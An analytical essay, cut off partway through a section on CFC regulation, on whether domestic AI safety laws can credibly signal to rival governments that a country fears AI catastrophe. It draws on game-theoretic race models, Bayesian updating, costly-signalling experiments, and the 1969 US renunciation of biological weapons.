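# Domestic AI safety laws as evidence to other countries of sincere concern about catastrophic risk

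## Why rival governments doubt each other's concern about AI catastrophe

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death or comparable damage. This could happen through misuse, as when someone makes a biological weapon with a model's help, or through loss of control, when a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also includes great-power war and lasting authoritarian rule, and treats how the world could reach a common understanding of these dangers as an open question. Since 2022, China, the European Union and several US states have adopted rules for companies that build AI, and some of these rules address catastrophic risk. Officials abroad study them because governments that compete over advanced AI do not know whether their rivals believe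 it could cause a catastrophe.

An analyst in Washington reading a new Chinese AI regulation, or one in Beijing reading a new Californian statute, may not be able to tell from its duties and penalties whether the lawmakers behind it are really worried about catastrophe. A government that fears catastrophe could have written the same text as one that wants tighter control of online speech or an advantage for its own firms.

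*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common argument in conversations about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The weak point is the claim that China won't slow down, which is a guess about another government's beliefs and plans. Thompson notes that many people in the industry defend this claim right after admitting they aren't experts on China.

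### What changes if the rival is worried

In this example, two governments can each restrain AI development or race. The table gives one government's payoff for each combination of moves, first if it is concerned about catastrophe and then if it is not. The concerned government's numbers come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The unconcerned government's numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

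| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government restrains | 10 if concerned, 2 if unconcerned | 0 either way |
| Government races | 2 if concerned, 3 if unconcerned | 1 either way |

If the rival races, both kinds of government race, because racing is worth 1 to them and restraint 0. They act differently only if the rival restrains itself. The concerned government then prefers restraint (10 against 2), while the unconcerned one races to take the lead (3 against 2). So a country's racing today reveals very little about its fears, since either kind of government would race against a rival it expected to race.

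Katzke and Futerman call the game between two concerned governments a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and each side chooses based on what it expects the other to do. Political scientists also call this game the stag hunt, after Rousseau's parable about hunters who must all cooperate to catch a stag. Snyder's survey of Robert Jervis's work, *Robert Jervis*, recounts how the political scientist used the stag hunt to show that states that want only security can still end up in an arms race.

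Two unconcerned governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better move whatever the rival does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives this result by assuming that each state maximises its own AI capability minus a weighted measure of its rival's, *U* = *m*(own) − ψ·*m*(rival), with ψ above zero. Safety work slows capability, so a country that pauses alone loses ground. The formula contains no term for catastrophe. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a later one. Even a government that accepts the risk could therefore act on this formula if it discounts the future heavily enough.

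A concerned government does better on average by restraining itself if the probability *p* that its rival will also restrain itself is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. Restraint yields 10*p* on average, while racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*). If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman make the general point that the more a government fears a race, the less assurance it needs that its rival will do the same.

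The 11 percent threshold is harder to reach than it sounds, because B's restraint also depends on whether B trusts A. Suppose country A sees a 30 percent chance that B is concerned about catastrophe, and a 30 percent chance that a concerned B would trust A enough to hold back. A then puts the chance that B will hold back at 9 percent, which is below the threshold, so A races. If B reasons the same way, both governments race even though both fear catastrophe, and each takes the other's racing as confirmation of its doubts.

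Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, present a fuller model of a race between a leader and a laggard. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and that pausing removes it. The outcome depends on how each state weighs the harm of losing control against the gain from winning safely. If both rate the harm low, they race, especially when they are nearly level. If both rate it very high, both pause without needing reassurance. In between, each would pause if it could count on the other to do the same, and according to the paper, the outcome then depends on trust and the signalling of intentions. The model also allows for a case where the leader pauses out of fear while the laggard, less afraid, races to catch up. An observer who took the laggard's AI law as proof of concern would mistake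 this case for the one where both pause.

These models show why it is worth finding out what a rival government believes about the risk, and that this belief matters most when fear is substantial but neither side would stop alone. They don't measure what any real government believes.

### Why the default is suspicion

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, expects leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing or guardrails to assume that it is sacrificing safety to get ahead. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, describes how such distrust leads developers and militaries to cut corners for fear of being outcompeted, and notes that caution is easier when they know others are being cautious too. But proving this caution can expose military or commercial secrets, and a general-purpose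 technology has too many uses for anyone to vouch for them all.

Psychological biases add to the distrust between rival governments. In Snyder's account, Jervis found that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see. They overestimate how much of the harm an opponent causes is intended, and underestimate how much the opponent is reacting to their own actions. A government that expects hostility can easily interpret a rival's safety law as, for example, a burden the rival will quietly waive for its own firms or a standard meant to hinder foreign ones.

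The United States and China each give the other reasons to doubt their concern about AI catastrophe. President Donald Trump has argued that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that warnings of an AI doomsday feel remote and Western to many people in China. Sheehan and Zhuang's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) found that many Chinese commentators questioned the motive when the head of the American AI company Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026.

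### Three claims inside "they take it seriously"

People who say that a government takes AI risk seriously may mean any of these:

- *Belief*: the government thinks the risk is real.
- *Payment*: it will give up money, speed or capability to reduce the risk.
- *Matching*: it would restrain itself if its rival did.

A government can believe that AI poses catastrophic risks and still be unwilling to make sacrifices to reduce them. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, gathered a good deal of evidence that concern about extreme risks was spreading among Chinese scientists and officials. Sheehan also found the country's leaders at least as worried about falling further behind the United States, and quoted a party phrase that advisers like to use: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the creation of CnAISDA,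 a Chinese AI safety body, as a victory for people who had long warned of catastrophe, but said it was unclear whether concrete commitments would follow. At the September 2026 summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, neither government agreed to slow AI development, though Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control and that the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

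Fear can even make a government race harder. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build a superintelligent system and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds one instead, which would end in either loss of control or American subjection. A state that puts its own survival first counts those two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds, even though it fully believes in the danger. It would stop if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent.

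*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race in which greater fear of catastrophe does not make a state more willing to wait. In the model, waiting does nothing to make a global catastrophe less likely, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect a state's choice between waiting and deploying. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, fear restrains both sides because the prize needed to justify a first strike grows with the damage the attacker expects in return. Roussel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about AI because in their model a state that pauses makes catastrophe less likely. The two models differ on whether one country's restraint lowers the danger for everyone. If several developers are close to the lead, it might lower the danger only slightly, and then even sincere fear would produce little restraint.

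A government may also be willing to spend on AI safety but not to match a rival's restraint, or the reverse. Sheehan's 2026 commentary recommends "AI safety in parallel", where each country reduces risks for its own security, regardless of what the other does. A government that follows this advice might spend heavily on testing and still refuse to slow down when its rival does. In principle, another government could be ready to match any restraint it sees but unwilling to go first, so it would have no AI safety laws even though its concern was real.

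A domestic AI safety law bears most directly on whether a government will accept burdens to reduce catastrophic risk, since it shows what the government has required of its own companies. Other countries have to infer from this whether the government believes the risk is real. An ordinary safety law gives them almost no evidence that the government would match their restraint, because its duties apply whatever other countries do.

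### Signals, indices and cheap talk

A signal is something a sender does or says to influence an observer. Signals differ in how much an insincere sender loses by sending them.

*Cheap talk* is a statement that burdens the speaker equally, usually not at all, whether or not it is sincere. For example, a seller who says that a car runs well would say the same about a car in poor condition.

A *costly signal* is an act meant to be seen that would be too burdensome to imitate for a sender who didn't hold the stated belief. For example, a car seller might offer a two-year warranty at their own expense, since repairs to a bad car would use up the profit. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of a state that mobilises troops in an international crisis, which shows that it will make real sacrifices to get its way.

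An *index* is behaviour that reveals a belief because nobody staged it for the observer or because it is hard to fake. For example, a used-car buyer might happen to learn that the seller has driven the car to work every day for years and plans to buy the same model again.

Jervis introduced the terms "signal" and "index" in a 1970 book, and Snyder equates them with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals, respectively. But it helps to distinguish indices from costly signals, because an index, unlike a costly signal, need not be aimed at an audience.

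An AI law can contain cheap talk, costly signals and indices. A preamble about protecting humanity is cheap talk. A testing duty that slows the country's leading companies may be a costly signal, if a government unconcerned about the risk would not have accepted the slowdown. The staff and laboratories that a ministry quietly assembles to carry out the tests are closer to an index. Sheehan's case for official dialogue relies on a similar kind of evidence. American officials can't take their Chinese counterparts' word that they take a risk "very seriously", but detailed talks often make clear whether the other side has put serious thought into it. Such talks build confidence in the rival's understanding of the risk, but not necessarily in its intentions.

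### The laws, and a word that means two things

China has built up its AI rules one measure at a time since 2022, largely through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and generative AI. Sheehan, in a 2026 commentary, calls these rules the most extensive and detailed in the world. They require companies to register and test models, and newer measures cover labels on AI-generated content, companion chatbots and AI agents.

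The EU AI Act of 2024 is a single law for the whole Union that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. Its systemic-risk duties place extra obligations on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models.

The United States has no comparable federal statute, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Congress could preempt these state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them.

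Chinese texts are also hard to interpret because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan's 2024 article explains that it can refer to the extreme risks that English speakers discuss as AI safety, to protecting a model against hackers, or to policing politically sensitive content. Where the meaning is unclear, Sheehan translates it as "safety/security". The CAC's first AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations aimed at stopping content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. An American who reads "safety evaluation" may instead picture a test of whether a model would help with biological weapons.

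It would be a mistake to dismiss every Chinese mention of AI safety as censorship. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for an oversight system for AI *anquan* (safety or security) in a policy blueprint that it issues about once every five years. The clause appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity, and a different section covers AI-generated content. Sheehan concludes from this that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind. It was less clear which threats it meant. An official explainer discussed jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, called for research to keep large general-purpose models safe and controllable.

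## How far a law should change an observer's mind

A government could have put the clause on AI *anquan* into the party's 2024 blueprint whether or not it feared AI catastrophe. The clause is still evidence of that fear if a government that had it would have been more likely to write the clause, and the larger the difference in likelihood, the stronger the evidence. An observer can put rough numbers on this comparison with Bayes' rule, then check them by considering what a government gives up and gains by passing a measure. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative and aren't estimates for any real country.

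### From a law to a probability

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A 40 percent chance that a rival is concerned about catastrophe means odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. When the rival passes a law, the observer multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a concerned government would pass such a law divided by the probability that an unconcerned one would:

new odds = old odds × P(law, if concerned) ÷ P(law, if unconcerned)

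In the table, the observer starts from 40 percent in every case. The broad law covers matters like fraud and deepfakes and mentions serious risks in general terms. The narrow duty requires developers to test their most capable models for loss of control before releasing them.

| What the observer sees | Probability if concerned | Probability if unconcerned | Likelihood ratio | 40 percent becomes |
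|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broad AI law | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 50 percent |
| A narrow loss-of-control duty | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 80 percent |
| No such duty | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 33 percent |

The narrow duty is strong evidence because an unconcerned government would almost never impose one, even though most concerned governments in this example don't either. Both kinds of government often pass broad laws, so a broad law changes the estimate by only ten points.

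An observer can easily read too much into the last row. If a rival has no rule on loss of control, the estimated probability that it is concerned should fall only from 40 percent to 33, because 70 percent of concerned governments wouldn't have such a rule either, perhaps because they lack the expertise to write one or fear for their own companies.

Two analysts who agree on every number in the table can still reach very different conclusions if their initial estimates differ. If one starts at 10 percent and the other at 40 percent, seeing the narrow duty raises the first analyst's estimate only to 40 percent.

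Even a small change can matter if a decision depends on it. In the earlier example of a race, country A put the chance that B would hold back at 9 percent, but needed it to be at least 11 percent to hold back itself. If B now passes the broad law, A's estimate of the chance that B is concerned rises from 30 to 39 percent. Its estimate of the chance that B will hold back rises to just under 12 percent, barely enough for A to hold back too. The narrow duty would raise the second estimate to about 22 percent. Both results assume that B's trust in A stays the same.

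### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the rival has passed a broad law that contains the narrow duty. If the duty can only appear inside a broad law, every government that adopts the duty has also adopted the law, so the probability of seeing both is still 0.3 for one type and 0.05 for the other. The observer's estimate should therefore stay at 80 percent. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios, 1.5 and 6, would give 9 and take the observer from 40 percent to 86, but that would be right only if the law and the duty were independent.

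On the same assumption, an observer who reads the broad law and finds that it lacks the duty should become slightly more doubtful that the government is concerned. A concerned government passes the broad law without the duty with probability 0.3 (0.6 minus 0.3), and an unconcerned one does so with probability 0.35. The observer's probability that the government is concerned therefore falls from 40 percent to 36 percent. An observer who saw only the headline would have raised it to 50 percent.

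Double counting distorts the estimate more when there are several related measures. Suppose five agencies each issue a measure with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An observer who starts at 40 percent and treats these as five independent pieces of evidence will end at 84 percent. But if all five measures carry out one decision by the leadership, the observer should count them as one piece of evidence and stop at 50 percent. The same applies when several American states pass near-copies of one bill. For each new measure, the observer should ask how likely it was *given the earlier ones*, first for a concerned government and then for an unconcerned one. If it was about equally likely for both, it adds almost no evidence.

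### When only a concerned government would pass the rule

Nobody can look up how often unconcerned governments pass loss-of-control duties, so figures like 0.05 have to come from somewhere else. One source is the sender's own incentives. Let

- *C* be what the rule costs the government,
- *B* be what the government gains if foreign observers believe it is concerned,
- *m* be the side benefit, such as tighter control of speech or protection for local firms, and
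- *s* be the value of the added safety, which only a concerned government sees.

An unconcerned government gains *B* + *m* − *C* from passing the rule. A concerned one gains *B* + *m* + *s* − *C*. The rule therefore separates the two types when

*B* + *m* ≤ *C* ≤ *B* + *m* + *s*.

At either end of this range, one of the governments is indifferent between passing the rule and not passing it. Below the range both governments pass it, and above the range neither does. In both cases they act alike, so an observer cannot tell them apart by whether they passed the rule.

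| Case | *B* | *m* | *s* | *C* | Unconcerned government's net gain | Concerned government's net gain | Who passes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side benefit | 10 | 0 | 6 | 12 | −2 | +4 | Only the concerned |
| Some side benefit | 10 | 5 | 6 | 12 | +3 | +9 | Both |
| No foreign audience | 0 | 8 | 6 | 12 | −4 | +2 | Only the concerned |
| Very high cost | 10 | 0 | 6 | 18 | −8 | −2 | Neither |

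The rule costs 12 in each of the first three cases, but an observer who looked only at the cost would miss that it reveals nothing in one of them.

A side benefit doesn't necessarily stop a rule from being evidence of concern, either. The side benefit is larger in the case with no foreign audience (8) than in the case where both governments pass the rule (5). But with nobody abroad to impress, an unconcerned government would gain only 8 and lose 12 from passing it, so it doesn't pass the rule. In this case the rule is an index of concern rather than a costly signal.

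The very costly rule could be a halt to all training of frontier models. Neither government would adopt it alone, so its absence is not evidence of indifference.

The range of costs that separates the two types is always *s* wide. Even a very frightened government can have a small *s*, for instance when several developers are close to the lead. With *s* at 1 and *B* at 10, only a cost between 10 and 11 would separate the types, and an observer could not measure costs that finely.

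In practice the observer is unsure about most of these quantities, and the likelihood ratio comes from that uncertainty. Take *B* = 10, *s* = 6 and *C* = 12 again, and suppose the observer thinks the side benefit is equally likely to be 0 or 5. A concerned government passes the rule either way, and an unconcerned one passes it only if the side benefit is 5. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, which raises the observer's estimate that the government is concerned from 40 percent to 57 percent. If the observer studies the country and lowers the chance of the larger side benefit to one in ten, the ratio becomes 10 and the estimate becomes 87 percent. The same law is now stronger evidence because the observer has ruled out most of the other reasons for passing it.

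An observer should usually start by assuming that a government had other reasons for its law. Altman and Quek (2024) looked for cases in which states had wasted resources only to prove a point, and found almost no clear-cut ones. States prefer spending that also benefits them directly, such as by improving their odds in a war or paying some of its costs in advance. Governments probably choose AI rules the same way, picking those that also serve some other purpose.

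### When an insincere government has more to gain

The example has so far assumed that both governments gain equally from being believed, but an unconcerned government may gain more. If a rival slows its own AI development because it trusts the new law, a concerned government gets a safer race, while an unconcerned one gets a chance to take the lead. If being believed is worth 17 to the unconcerned government and 10 to the concerned one, with no side benefit and *s* still at 6, the unconcerned government will accept a cost of up to 17 and the concerned one only up to 16. There is then no cost at which only the concerned government would pass the rule, and at a cost between 16 and 17 only the unconcerned government would pass it.

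Patell and Guest make this argument about a different promise, one by the United States never to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. An aggressive United States would want to be believed even more than a restrained one, since it would escape a preventive attack now and could dominate its rivals later. It would therefore match any sacrifice the restrained one made to be believed. They add that the prize could be so large that sacrifices that look heavy today would no longer deter anyone.

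The political scientist Andrew Kydd reached a much more hopeful conclusion about reassurance between states. In his model, as *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains it, a hostile state and a benign one lose equally if someone exploits their cooperation, but only the hostile state loses something by passing up a chance to exploit others. The hostile state therefore always loses more by cooperating. However little the two sides trust each other, there is some first step that a benign state would risk and a hostile one would not.

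The two arguments differ on whether the insincere government gives up anything now. Patell and Guest's aggressor isn't yet able to dominate anyone, so it loses nothing by waiting, while Kydd's hostile state loses an opportunity immediately. AI rules can fit either argument. A reporting form burdens both kinds of government about equally. A duty that delays the country's best models might mean a loss of 12 for a government that fears catastrophe and 20 for one that cares mainly about the lead, so even a gain of 17 wouldn't tempt the second. An observer should therefore give more weight to a rule that slows frontier development than to one that creates paperwork, even if companies spend the same amount on both.

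### Four kinds of cost

The timing of a cost also matters, as does whether its final size depends on what the sender does later. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to send a costly signal, sinking costs and tying hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these are only two of four possible combinations of timing and dependence on later behavior. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

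| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | An example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk | At the start | No | Licensing and registration of AI algorithms |
| Instalment | Later | No | Tracking the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible | At the start | Yes, the sender recovers some of it by keeping its word | Investment in AI models that people can interpret |

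Most real signals combine several of these kinds of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. When Washington has only announced the base, all of these costs are still to come.

By that reasoning, CSET is only partly right to classify licensing and registration as sunk costs. The label fits the money a government spends on setting up a licensing office. But most of the burden comes later, each time a company submits a new model and waits for an answer. When a licensing law passes, it's largely a promise to take on that burden in instalments. Quek notes that such a promise is worth less if the sender can stop keeping it, and then needs something else to back it up, such as a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. A government can break the promise by repealing the law or by approving every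 application without scrutiny.

A licensing law can also contain the other two kinds of cost. Ministers who have told the public that unlicensed models are dangerous will look foolish if they exempt a favourite company, which somewhat ties their hands. If the licensing office hires people who can test models, any later restriction becomes cheaper to carry out, which makes part of the original expense reducible. An observer can assess each of these parts of the law separately.

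Companies pay most of the fees for licensing and bear most of the delays. *C* in the separation condition is only the indirect cost to the government, such as slower growth or angry firms. That cost may be zero even when a rule ruins a firm, if the government dislikes the firm. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments.

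Costs that depend on later conduct can deter the unconcerned government that gains 17 from being believed. Suppose the duty costs 12, 7 of the 17 comes from scrapping the duty once the rival has slowed down, and scrapping it carries a penalty of 8. The unconcerned government would end up with 17 − 12 − 8 = −3 if it scrapped the duty and 10 − 12 = −2 if it kept it, so it never passes the duty. The concerned government doesn't plan to scrap the duty and still comes out 4 ahead. A sunk cost can't deter only the unconcerned government, because both governments pay it whatever they do next.

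For the same reason, Patell and Guest favour reducible costs over sunk or instalment costs. One of their proposals is escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and forfeit them if it broke its promise. They concede that nobody has much experience with such arrangements and that the sums might have to be enormous. Ordinary AI statutes include no such penalty. The closest equivalent is the political embarrassment of repeal, which may be slight if voters care more about winning the AI race than about keeping a promise to foreigners.

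Reducible costs don't have to be large to persuade a rival. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. As Quek recounts, this was among the key reports that reached Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev just before he wrote to propose a settlement. Preparing hospitals cost little compared with a war and did nothing to help the United States win one, but it made sense mainly for a government that thought it might have to fight. Plans and staff for handling an AI emergency could be similarly informative, since a government that considered such an emergency science fiction would have little use for them.

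### Warnings that look like a tactic

Governments usually justify a safety law by pointing to evidence of danger. In a race, rivals have reason to doubt that evidence, because the government could benefit if it persuaded them to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, analyzes this problem for two competing AI labs. Each lab has a private system for detecting signs of danger. It decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other lab.

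The two labs in the model require too high a level of risk before they will act, because acting early could set them back in the race. As a result, even a compelling warning fails to make them act together. A lab that discloses only the evidence that makes the danger look worse also undermines trust in everything the two labs share. A warning is most credible when the other lab is already close to being able to check the evidence for itself.

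The model is about labs, but a government that calls for caution while racing has the same credibility problem, because it gives up nothing by issuing a warning. A law that binds the government's own developers is a real sacrifice, but it does not make the accompanying evidence any more trustworthy. A suspicious rival could accept that the sacrifice is real and still think that lawmakers had exaggerated the danger. Test methods that foreign scientists can repeat would do more to reduce that suspicion than a stricter law would.

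### Whether people believe costly signals

The reasoning above describes how observers *should* react. Political scientists have tested how people do react, mostly using threats of war. In *Rationalist Causes of War*, Quek (2013) set up a game in which two players want the same prize and one threatens to fight for it. The computer makes the threatening player either resolved or a bluffer, with equal probability, and the other player doesn't know which. The threatening player can give up 2 points to make the threat or make it without giving up any. A bluffer who gives up the points ends up with at most 1 point, while one who doesn't gets at least 2, so a bluffer should never give them up. The other player should therefore back off whenever the threatening player gives up the points and defy the threat otherwise.

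In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) ran the game for money with 339 American adults online and 64 students in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Resolved players tended to pay, but receivers were no more likely to back off when they saw that the sender had paid. Quek calls this a sender-receiver gap, because senders expected their payment to influence receivers, who ignored it. In theory, no receiver should have backed off from a free threat either, but 51 percent did online and 56 percent did in the laboratory.

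Tingley and Walter (2011) found in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* that threats that cost nothing to make deterred opponents in the early rounds of a game. So people may well give too much weight to the preamble of an AI law and too little to the expensive duties it imposes.

Other evidence is more favorable to the theory. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), surveyed members of the Israeli parliament as well as the public, and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved people thought a country was. The size of the cost may partly explain why the results differ. Quek's game used a cost of 2 on a scale that ran to 10, and Quek's later experiments found that sunk costs of that size have no effect.

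Those experiments in the 2020 paper involved 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat's cost to X was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was "extremely costly". Each person saw only one kind of cost and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

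| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a small cost was no better than none. Ratings even fell slightly, though the drop could have been due to chance. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal how little the sender is willing to bear. Only reducible costs worked both when small and when large. Instalment costs were the weakest, and even the difference between a threat with no cost and one with a very high instalment cost could have been due to chance. If observers of AI laws react in the same way, they will discount future burdens, which make up most of the burden of a new licensing regime.

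The first column suggests some caution about comparing one kind of cost with another. A threat that costs nothing is the same in every row, yet its rating ranges from 3.11 to 4.45, depending on how the text described the zero. In every row except the last, raising the cost from 0 to 10 changes the rating by less than that spread.

The experiment by Yoder and Haynes comes closer to the case of an AI law meant to reassure a rival rather than threaten it. They had 321 people, nearly all students at Purdue University, play Kydd's two-round game in pairs, which produced 8,046 observations. Benign players earned the most when both players cooperated, while hostile players earned the most when they exploited a partner who cooperated. Players knew the chance that their partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The first round's stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice those of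 the second. After the first round, each player guessed whether their partner was benign or hostile and stated how confident they were.

Cooperation was better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher, as the theory predicts. Benign players made up less than 60 percent of those who cooperated in the first round at the lowest stakes, and nearly 85 percent at the highest. If about half of all players were benign, which is the average of the three settings, those shares correspond to likelihood ratios of under 1.5 and almost 6. Players also trusted a partner more after the partner cooperated at higher stakes.

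However, the players trusted each other too little. Kydd's model predicts that pairs of benign players should always cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, but even in the most favourable of these, only 54 percent did. When players started with a one-third chance that their partner was benign, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs ended in conflict, even at the medium stakes where reassurance should work best. Low initial trust also made benign players less willing to offer cooperation. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that foreign ministries may be better at this than undergraduates, but ministries may also put the initial chance that the other side is benign below one third.

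Yoder and Haynes looked at benign players in situations where cooperating first would have paid off. Some were too pessimistic to do so. After seeing their partner cooperate, these players raised their estimate that the partner was benign by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated first. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, against 79 percent for the others.

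## Earlier cases of unilateral restraint and whether rivals believed them

Researchers can't run Kydd's game on real foreign ministries in a laboratory, but governments have sometimes given something up unilaterally while a rival watched. In some cases, archives and memoirs now show more of what the rival was thinking. The four cases here are too few, and too famous, to give a success rate. They are more useful for showing why rivals doubt restraint, even when it is real.

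### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce lethal biological agents and "all other methods of biological warfare", and would confine research to defensive work such as immunisation (copy of statement in the Meselson Archive). The United States kept its word, destroying its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converting the facilities (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*).

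The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the government had already decided the weapons were not militarily useful. Documents at the National Security Archive show that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for the review that led to the decision partly because he expected criticism of the chemical and biological programmes.

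The Soviets doubted that the Americans had ended their biological weapons programme at all. In August 1972 four Soviet officials, led by the health minister Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories that were being converted into cancer research centres. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that the conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the building much as the Army had left it. Slides from a talk on the Soviet programme, held by a security studies centre at the University of Maryland (CISSM, 2013), describe the official visitors as "dismissive, disdainful".

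Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists, all of whom had attended briefings where the KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists found this a crude appeal to patriotism. The KGB usually said that the Army's laboratories had closed but the work had moved to universities and private companies, so a tour of an Army laboratory could not have disproved the claim.

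At the end of 1971, before Petrovsky's visit, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention the following April, after the two superpowers had removed on-site verification from the British draft. The Soviet Union broke the treaty from the day it took effect in 1975. Its programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, including plants that together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

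It's hard to say how much the doubts about Nixon's decision contributed to this. American intelligence had encouraged them. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American weapons research, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent reported that the United States was secretly continuing the work. The National Security Council found out in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The two statements are compatible, since one is about anthrax and the other about the whole programme, but the evidence for both is thin.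 Leitenberg drew on interviews and on party documents that never mention the deception, but those documents date from 1986 to 1992, and the records of the original decision are still secret.

Zilinskas gives several reasons for the expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme that have little to do with American behaviour. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and leading scientists wanted money for genetic engineering. The most influential, Yuri Ovchinnikov, reputedly said that the party would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. Some officers thought biological weapons were useless, and the American decision to give them up may have strengthened their case. Zilinskas infers that the programme's main advocate in the military responded by insisting that the American programme had continued in secret.

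The heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew that the Americans had stopped. Zilinskas thinks they had seen the raw evidence, but that it didn't necessarily reach the people making decisions. The CISSM slides list another possible motive, the chance to gain a one-sided advantage once the American programme ended. So some Soviet leaders may have believed Nixon and taken advantage of the halt, while scientists lower down disbelieved him because the KGB told them to.

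The secrecy continued inside the Soviet government until the end. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal papers about a 1979 anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested sharing a little information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet denial, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. That May a senior Politburo member sent the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev a slanted account of the programme and, according to the CISSM slides, added that the United States was doing the same. The people who ran the programme still found that claim useful more than twenty years after Nixon's announcement.

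### CFCs in spray cans, 1978

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. In March 1978 three American agencies banned CFCs as aerosol propellants (EPA, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*, 1993). They still allowed other uses, including some in spray cans.

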